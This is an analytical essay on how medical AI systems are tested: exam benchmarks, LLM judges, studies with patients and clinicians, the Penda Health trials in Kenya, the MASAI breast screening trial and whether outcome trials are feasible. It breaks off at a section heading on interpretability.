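Becker's reported OpenAI's claim that its model outperforms physicians on this test in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The claim means that the model's written replies earned more rubric points than replies physicians wrote without AI. About a third of the conversations came from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. This selection should have worked against OpenAI's models, so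 it is unlikely to explain their lead, but it also means the score doesn't estimate how well a model handles an ordinary day's questions.

Some of the lead could come from longer replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers, and both scored higher when they wrote more. HealthBench Professional penalizes long replies. Slides by a physician, Onyeije (2026), put the penalty at 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so a reply of 4,000 characters loses about six points out of 100. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on how much a busy clinician minds reading the extra text.

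### Suites of clinical tasks

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) built MedHELM to cover more of the work that clinicians do. With the help of 29 clinicians, they listed 121 tasks in 22 groups and assembled 35 benchmarks, at least one for each group. In one benchmark, the model calculates medical values from a patient's notes, and in another it assigns billing codes. Software scores the 22 benchmarks that have fixed answers, and a "jury" of three language models rates the free-text answers in the other 13.

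The coverage is less complete than the number of tasks suggests. Fifteen of the 22 groups have only one benchmark, so a single dataset often represents several tasks.

In the 2025 results, nine models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 (out of 1) on communication with patients but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. Bedi and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' strength in writing. The scoring could also explain it, because a jury can give partial credit to a mediocre letter, while an exact-match rule gives none to a nearly correct answer. These scores are therefore better for comparing models on one kind of task than for deciding which tasks to hand over to a model.

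Fourteen of MedHELM's benchmarks are private. This protects patients and keeps the questions out of models' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Warner and colleagues instead built Medmarks from 30 open benchmarks and ran it on 61 models. The best model depended on the type of task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on tasks with checkable answers but eighth of twelve on open-ended ones.

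Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a more recent ranking called the *Healthcare & Medical Index*. Claude Opus 5.5 led it in October 2026 with a score of 58. Half of the index's weight comes from general tests of office work, software use and academic questions, so the score only partly measures medical skill.

### Tests built from patient records

Exam questions contain little beyond what the candidate needs, but a patient's record may run to hundreds of pages, most of them irrelevant to the question. Wisedocs, a company that makes software for reviewing medical claims, designed a test called MLCR to measure how well models handle such records. The company's *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes ten synthetic cases, each with 50 to 150 summaries of medical visits. An easy question is when an injury happened, and a harder one is why the patient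 hasn't been able to return to work, which no single document states.

Artificial Analysis runs the 60 hardest questions three times per model, and three language models vote on each answer. An answer passes only if it contains no false claim and omits nothing important. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* gave these top scores in late November 2026:

| Measure | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No false claims | GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.9% |
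| Nothing important missing | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.8% |
| Both | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43.9% |

The main weakness of the best models on this test is that they leave out information, which a reader is less likely to notice than a false statement. The second-place model passed 41.7% of the time, about four fewer answers in 180 than the first-place model.

The scores can't show progress since the summer. In August, Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* reported a 64.4% pass rate for the older Claude Fable 5, well above November's best score, so the scoring or the questions have probably changed. The test also uses invented records and measures an insurance reviewer's work, which is only part of what a clinician does with real records.

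Zhao and colleagues used real laboratory reports from Chinese patients in 365 of their items. The model receives the report and a little context, but the prompt doesn't state the problem. Physicians wrote the grading criteria and linked each medical claim to a passage in a published source, and an automated grader applied the criteria. The ten models had scored at least 97.5% on guideline questions, but they earned only 18% to 45% of the available points on these items, with OpenEvidence scoring highest.

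On average, the models earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant information but only 16% for recommendations. They earned 17% for matching the evidence to the case, but a correct answer would lose those points if it didn't name a supporting source, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that the models used the wrong rule.

Some tests measure how a model revises its estimate of a diagnosis when given new information. In a script concordance test, the candidate reads a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then rates how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become, usually from −2 to +2. Scorers compare the rating with those of a panel of experts. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a set of 750 such items on which ten models did much worse than on multiple-choice exams. The models chose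 the extreme ratings too often and rarely rated a finding as making no difference. ER-Reason applies the same method to cases from a real emergency department.

No test that Jiang and colleagues reviewed checks whether a model recognises that a later entry in a patient's record has replaced an earlier one. A model that missed this might recommend a drug the patient's doctor had already stopped.

### Construct validity

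A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test without construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

Drawing on psychology, Alaa and colleagues argue that a medical benchmark needs evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. They start from the premise that medical knowledge and clinical reasoning, like depression, cannot be measured directly. Psychologists trust a depression questionnaire because they have compared its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses and checked that its questions cover the main symptoms.

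They then argue that the evidence supporting licensing exams applies only to people. Examiners refined these exams over decades by observing human candidates, and researchers could compare the candidates' scores with their later careers. The exam can leave much untested because a person who passes has normally also spent years examining patients, but a model has no such background. Real practice also differs from the exam because patients don't arrive with a tidy summary and a list of possible answers.

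The last premise is that hospitals already hold records of what doctors decided about real patients, so researchers can test whether exam scores predict performance on those records. Alaa and colleagues conclude that researchers should do this before anyone uses a benchmark to rank models.

Deborah Raji, one of their co-authors, made a related argument with other colleagues in *NEJM AI* in February 2025. In the Science News interview *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, she argues that the less a test resembles a system's intended use, the less it reveals about how the system will fail there. Exam questions resemble few of the jobs that hospitals want models to do, and because they draw on physicians' knowledge, they leave out what nurses and other staff know. Yet exam results have raised expectations that hospitals are now acting on. Researchers should therefore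 build tests from records of how staff use the models.

Raji claims that exam results lead hospitals to adopt models but gives no figures, and this claim is the hardest to check. The claim that exam scores are a poor guide to clinical work is easier to test.

### Do exam scores hold up?

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, altered about 26,000 exam questions so that models could rely less on the answer options. In some, they replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct". In others, they removed the options or asked the model to identify every true statement in a list. The best model's score fell by 28 percentage points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones.

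Part of that drop was inevitable. A random guess is right 20% of the time when choosing one of five options, but only about 3% of the time when judging which of five statements are true. Doctors would probably score lower on the altered questions too. The result shows that the original scores depended heavily on the format, but it does not show how much medical knowledge the models lacked. Lasik and colleagues found little sign that the models had memorised the questions. They also cite earlier research in which models beat simple baselines when shown only the answer options.

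Alaa and colleagues compared models' performance on exam questions with their performance on real records. They matched each MedQA question to ten notes from a large hospital in which the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. They calculated how often a model was right about the matched patients when it had answered the exam question correctly. The last column below gives the rate when it had answered incorrectly. That rate follows from the other three columns if they all cover the same cases.

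| Model | MedQA | Records, all cases | Records, if exam answer right | Records, if exam answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

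Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer gives little information about how a model will do on real cases, because the fourth column is not much higher than the third. But the third column includes the cases in the fourth, so this comparison understates the difference a correct answer makes. Comparing the fourth column with the last shows that a correct exam answer was quite informative for four of the seven models, but made almost no difference for GPT-4.

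Alaa and colleagues make a stronger point about rankings. The order of the seven models on MedQA had almost no relation to their order on the records, where Llama 3, sixth on the exam, came first. Seven models are too few to be conclusive, though, and GPT-4 often gave no answer about the real notes, which lowered its score for reasons that may have little to do with medical knowledge. The researchers also acknowledge that two cases can share a drug or diagnosis code without being clinically similar.

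Exam scores are also a poor guide with current models because, if every model gets at least 97% of the questions right, the scores can't predict which will do better on anything else. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the models ranked differently even between the two open-ended parts, with a correlation of 0.19 between the rankings (confidence interval −0.51 to 0.73).

None of this shows that models are bad at clinical work. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which an advanced model matched or exceeded physicians at text-based triage, including in a comparison of second opinions on real emergency patients. The model's exam score would not have been good evidence of this ability.

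### Language models as judges

Physicians can't read every answer in a test with thousands of items and dozens of models, so most open-ended benchmarks now use a language model to score them. In *PhysAssistBench*, described in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model also writes the yes-or-no criteria. It is instructed to check the reference answer's conclusions before basing criteria on them.

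Bedi and colleagues compared the ratings of MedHELM's jury with those of clinicians using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and around 0 when their ratings are unrelated. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, while clinicians' average agreement with one another was 0.43. Bedi and colleagues call this good agreement and conclude that the jury can stand in for clinicians.

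The data are too limited to conclude that the jury surpassed the clinicians. The comparison used 56 answers from two of the 13 open-ended benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury is 0.10 to 0.69. The jury did worse than the clinicians on notes written from doctors' conversations with patients (0.31 against 0.46) but better on answers to medical questions (0.63 against 0.52). BERTScore, a program that only measures how similar a text is to a reference answer, also scored higher than the clinicians overall, at 0.44, though few people would accept it as a replacement for them.

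A higher figure would still leave two problems. Before the comparison, Bedi and colleagues rescaled every rater's scores to the same average and spread, so scoring every answer far too generously would not have lowered the jury's agreement with clinicians. If clinicians agree with one another at only 0.43, their ratings are also an unreliable standard. The result supports using the jury for rough comparisons between models, but not for deciding whether a model's notes are good enough for patients.

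Judges seem to do better with narrow yes-or-no questions. Zhao and colleagues compared their judge with the majority view of three physicians on 1,296 criteria. The judge agreed with the majority on 94.5% of them, while individual physicians agreed with a reference based on their colleagues' judgments 92.3% of the time. However, all the answers came from one model. Agreement was also weaker on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, which is where the physicians disagreed most with one another.

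Lasik and colleagues found that the judge they tested was too lenient. Medical experts accepted 220 of 743 answers to open-ended exam questions, but the judge accepted 270, which would raise a model's score from 30% to 36%. The judge tended to reward overlap with the reference answer and to miss mistakes in any extra material.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects scores. After Wisedocs revised its instructions, two of its judges agreed on the accuracy of 62.3% of answers in a calibration sample, up from 12.9%. Some of the changes were clearly sensible, such as no longer counting an omission as a false statement. But judges can agree on the same mistake, so only a comparison with human experts could show that the new scores are more correct. Changing the judge can also affect scores. Warner and colleagues replaced HealthBench's original judge with a cheaper one, so a HealthBench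 score from Medmarks is not directly comparable with one from OpenAI.

### The case for benchmarks

Alaa and colleagues want to keep benchmarks. Testing whether a model improves care requires access to a working health system, which most researchers lack, and a simulated patient is also a constructed test that needs validating. A benchmark lets any team repeat another's test on the same items.

Running a benchmark is also cheap. Bedi and colleagues estimate that all of MedHELM cost between $805 and $1,806 per model at May 2025 prices. For GPT-4o mini, the jury accounted for $766 of the $805. Speed also matters, because a trial with patients may finish after the model has gone out of use. GPT-5.2 was among the leading models in Medmarks in May 2026, and by November Artificial Analysis was testing GPT-6.2.

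Benchmarks can also screen out unsafe systems. In 2025, OpenAI found errors in 20.6% of GPT-4o's replies to a set of urgent health conversations, compared with 0.4% for a version of GPT-5. A hospital could reasonably reject the first model for emergency advice without running a trial, but the second would still need further testing because a good score proves little.

Tests of medical language models work best when they score safety items separately. Jiang and colleagues describe a study with five difficult scenarios in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. An average over all the criteria would have hidden this difference.

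Screening tests still need to reflect real use, because a format that doesn't can make a safe system look dangerous. Kucharski quotes researchers who found that how often a consumer health tool underestimated urgency depended heavily on the test's format. Kucharski also asks whether people would have dismissed the licensing exam as unrepresentative if OpenEvidence had done badly on it. Hospitals can avoid the temptation to dismiss a test because of its results by deciding which failures would rule a model out before they see any scores.

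Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leave the hospital. Researchers would then favour the benchmarks validated in the most hospitals. But the link between exam answers and real cases varied greatly among the seven models they tested, so hospitals might have to repeat the check for each new generation of models. The check also wouldn't account for the people who use a model. In an Oxford experiment, members of the public who consulted language models did far worse than the models did alone.

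## Effects on decisions and on patients

Recommending a medical AI system because it scored well on a test involves an argument with several steps. For patients to benefit from better decisions, all of the following have to be true:

1. The system gives correct answers to cases that experts have written up for it.
2. It also gives correct answers when its intended users describe the case.
3. Users accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones.
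4. Their better decisions change the care that patients receive.
5. The new care improves patients' health.

Accuracy tests on prepared cases support only the first statement. Researchers have tested the others by giving AI systems to members of the public, doctors and networks of clinics.

### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment with the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action in each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

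The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient in one or two scenarios each. Participants chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three randomly assigned groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

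| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

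The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used a language model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of the participants who used a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have. All four groups chose the correct course of action about equally often, 43% of the time overall, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

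On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations with participants, compared with 95% when they received the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 participants had left important information out of their first message. Only seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor would have asked questions.

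The models also responded inconsistently to similar messages. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

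The gap between 95% and 34.5% may overstate how much information people lost, because participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists more has more chances to include a relevant one. The models alone were also far from reliable at choosing a course of action, averaging 56%. The loss was smaller for that decision, which matters more for safety, and was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

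Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a story, so they may have tried less hard than people with real symptoms. But that can't explain why the control group did better, since its members had the same task and payment.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were almost unrelated to how well participants did in the matching scenario. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

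The researchers also repeated the experiment in 300 simulated conversations, with one language model playing the patient and consulting another. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right course of action 57% of the time, doing better than the real participants on both. One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient writes complete messages and processes all of a long reply.

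Simulated patients also didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult. For the course of action, a scenario that was ten points easier for simulated patients was only two to three points easier for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

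### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so their percentages don't describe the chatbots people use now. Newer models sometimes misjudge urgency even without a human user. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five recent models were right 63.6% of the time when they had to choose one of four letters and 70.1% when they could answer naturally. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 81.5% in the natural format. The scenarios differ from those in the Oxford experiment, so these figures don't measure progress since 2024.

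A better model could still fail in the same way if users leave out symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap" because most tests begin after someone has turned a patient's account into a tidy case. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) suggests that chatbots should ask for the missing context, as doctors do. Such questions would address the first loss of information in the Oxford experiment, but users would still have to recognise the right suggestion among several.

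Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a 2026 model and human users. The closest study is a trial registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It compared a language model with ordinary internet searches, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but no results seem to be available yet.

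Google has tested a newer chatbot on real patients, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations. With only 98 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could be nearly 4%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off than with the clinic's usual questions.

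### Clinicians advised by AI

Clinicians also often do worse with a system's help than the system does alone, even though they should have fewer of these difficulties because they know which findings matter and can judge an answer. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than they did either way. In another, physicians who used a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than those who didn't, and the model did best by itself.

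Such results can come from over-reliance, where clinicians follow a system's wrong advice, or from under-reliance, where they ignore its correct advice. To measure either, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without the system.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded this for 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites them, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. They also show how the physicians' final answers depended on who was right at first:

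| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians under-relied on CORA in 61 of the 171 cases where it could have corrected them, and over-relied on it in 17 of the 48 where it could have misled them. Both rates are about 36%. Under-reliance caused more errors here only because CORA was usually right. With a less accurate system, the same habits would produce more over-reliance. If the physicians had always known when to trust CORA, they would have answered 94% of the questions correctly, more than either they or CORA did alone.

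It doesn't follow that CORA should work without physicians, because the questions came with all the relevant findings written out, whereas in a clinic somebody has to examine the skin and take the history. For a hospital that will keep its doctors in charge, the more relevant comparison is between doctors with and without the system, and the system helped. Every physician answered alone first, so some of the improvement might have come from looking at each question a second time.

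Experiments with medical students show how much the benefit of a language model depends on the task. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of the others.

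*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small trial with the opposite result. Teams of students managed simulated injuries, and access to a language model made them neither faster nor more accurate. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. The teams with the model often stopped to read its output and left decisions to it, which is a sign of over-reliance. A long written answer is probably more useful for a puzzling diagnosis than for an emergency.

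### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has produced some of the most informative evidence on what happens after clinicians' decisions improve. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years instead of completing a full medical degree. Penda's AI Consult software uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they enter them. It displays a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

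In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied Penda's introduction of an AI decision support tool between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The abstract gives the total as 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

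The clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, avoiding one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, about 35% of visits involved a diagnostic error and 55% a treatment error.

Patients reported a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients responded. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

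The physicians judged the quality of care from the notes. This is a serious limitation because AI Consult reads those notes and asks for missing details. A clinician who examined a child's ears but didn't write it down may have appeared to make an error that AI Consult would have prevented. Some of the improvement could therefore be in the records rather than the care.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a trial to measure patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants called the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by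 a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure without knowing which group the patients were in.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
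| Correct decision on antibiotics for fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The raw percentages for treatment failure slightly favour the control group, but the odds ratio adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians favours AI Consult. The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, and another had 90 and 585. If the clinics with more patients in the AI group also had more treatment failures for other reasons, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better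 guide, but it isn't statistically significant either. It is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The notes clearly improved, as they had in the earlier study. But the researchers found no improvement in the specific decisions they checked, such as prescriptions for fever or malaria and diagnoses of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small. Still, one would expect this pattern if the tool improved the records more than the care.

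Another explanation is that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified 72% of the time, so under-reliance was common in real care too.

In the 2025 study, clinicians had also ignored many alerts at first. Penda then coached them and showed them how often they left serious alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The benefit grew after that. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to see its effect in routine care.

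The paper on the AI Consult trial concludes that the tool was safe but did not reduce treatment failure. "Safe" is stronger than the data allow, because the trial was too small to detect rare harms, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. "Did not reduce" also needs some caution, because the trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That would be a surprisingly large effect for software that comments on notes. The trial would probably have missed a reduction of a quarter, which would still be worth having.

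### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial gave a more favourable result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within about two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

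This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one, not whether it is better. The researchers had decided in advance that the interval cancer rate could be at most 20% higher with AI. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that limit. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

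Sensitivity was also higher in the AI group (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures and the interval cancer rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. The AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the roughly 80 extra cancers found at screening were not matched by a reduction in cancers during follow-up.

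Some of those extra cancers might have appeared later, and finding those early could help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would do more harm than good. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. The trial did not show whether fewer women die of breast cancer. The much larger British EDITH trial may at least give a more precise estimate of the effect on interval cancers.

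MASAI probably succeeded partly because its task avoids several problems in the other experiments. The system receives a standard image, so no patient has to describe symptoms. Its output goes to specialists who make the same decision all day, and there is an established treatment for what they find. The system also reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do.

### Reviews of randomised trials

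Results from reviews that combine many trials are more favourable than the Kenyan result, at least in cardiology. EMJ's *AI Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes* describes a systematic review of randomised trials in which AI significantly improved workflow, patient engagement and cardiovascular outcomes.

Such a result shows that some AI systems can help patients, but it is weak evidence for any particular product because the trials in such a review test very different systems. One program may speed up the reading of heart scans, while another warns doctors about patients at high risk. A hospital buying the first can't assume that it will have the benefits of the second. Also, few of the device trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found were designed mainly to measure patient outcomes.

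Other reviewers started out more cautious. Ong, Johnson and Leeson, in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, searched for trials up to April 2026 because they considered the evidence on effectiveness inconsistent. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (2026) calls the clinical impact of these systems uncertain because most intensive care studies focus on developing models rather than testing them prospectively.

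### Are outcome trials feasible?

The strongest practical objection to requiring outcome trials is the number of patients they need. After their first results, Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to measure hospital admissions and deaths. Two independent academics calculated that detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided against the extension.

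The standard sample-size formula gives a similar answer. In the control group, 0.37% of patients went to hospital or died. A trial would need about 118,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of a quarter in that rate, even if patients' results were independent of each other. Treatment failure is more common, and detecting a reduction from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, with the same allowance for clustering that Agweyu and colleagues used.

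Clustering matters because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so another patient of that clinician adds less information than a patient of a new clinician. At 90 patients per clinician, as in the trial's plan, a trial of 32,000 patients would need about 360 clinicians. Penda employs little more than 100, so such a trial would have to recruit other clinics, not just run for longer.

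Trials are also slow compared with how quickly the software changes. GPT-4o was already an old model when Agweyu and colleagues published their results, and they describe their findings as a benchmark for that time. MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022, but its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. A hospital could reasonably object that such trials only evaluate products it would no longer buy.

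One reply is that trials test how clinicians use a model as well as the model itself. Clinicians ignored or only partly followed just over four in five of the red alerts reviewed, and a more accurate model would not by itself make them follow those alerts. The design of the alerts, the training and the clinicians' workload may stay much the same when the model changes. Findings about these factors should therefore remain useful for longer than an accuracy score, though a new model that raises more false alarms could still change how clinicians respond.

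Trials can be smaller and cheaper if they measure the process of care, such as errors, prescriptions or time spent, because these measures change more often than deaths do. They are good evidence when other research has already shown that the process affects health. For example, if a tool gets a proven drug to more heart attack patients, researchers don't need to test the drug again. Better notes have no established link to recovery, and the Kenyan trial shows why researchers should not assume one.

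Some process measures matter in themselves. A clinic could save money, for example, without any change in patients' health. Agweyu and colleagues found that antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient with AI Consult, while the language model cost $0.04 per patient. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it doesn't include the cost of building and maintaining the system.

Researchers can also build trials into routine care. Penda wanted to introduce AI Consult gradually anyway, and choosing the first users at random made a comparison possible at little extra cost. In 79 days, its clinics recorded 52,409 visits that met the 2025 study's criteria. At that rate, they would reach 118,000 in about six months. Follow-up would be harder because most patients didn't respond to the routine calls, and the shortage of clinicians would remain. But MASAI enrolled over 100,000 women in 20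 months because they were already coming for screening, so a large national programme could reach the figure that made an extension impractical in Nairobi.

The amount of evidence required could also depend on how much harm a system might do. Bean and colleagues recommend testing systems with real users before any public release, then testing those that do well in more realistic conditions. For a program that drafts appointment letters, user testing and regular checks may be enough. A chatbot that tells people whether to call an ambulance could first talk to volunteers, then to patients under a doctor's supervision, as Google's did, and then enter a randomised trial. This would stop many poor systems early and reserve expensive trials for those that could do serious good or harm.

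The difficulty with this approach is that even a small risk can affect many people when a system is in constant use. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day. If AI Consult seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, it would harm at least one a day on average, but the trial would have had only about five such cases among the 4,693 patients in its AI group. The control group had 17 hospital admissions and deaths, so five extra cases in the AI group would have been indistinguishable from chance. To detect a harm that rare, Penda would have to keep comparing patients' results after the trial, for instance by giving each new version to a random half of its clinicians first.

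## Interpretability and how to test it

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system gave an output. The dermatologists who used CORA and the clinical officers who used AI Consult often rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. They might have judged the advice better if they could have seen what it was based on. But "interpretability" covers three things, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

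A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation, such as a score that a doctor can add up on paper. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes such models as limited in form, for example to a few variables or to a risk that can only rise with age.

An added explanation, often called "post hoc", comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model, such as a neural network with millions of weights. A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output most. Feature scores do the same for data in a table. SHAP, a common method, divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction into contributions from age, blood pressure and so on.

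A language model generates its written reasoning in the same way as any other text, so reasoning that reads like a record of how the model reached its answer may not be accurate.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output, and useful if it helps someone decide. Suppose a pneumonia model responds to a label that portable X-ray machines print in the corner of the image. A heat map that highlights the label is faithful, but it is useful only if the doctor recognises it as a warning. A map that highlights the lungs would look more convincing but would be unfaithful. A readable model serves as its own explanation, so that explanation is always faithful.

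### The asthma rule

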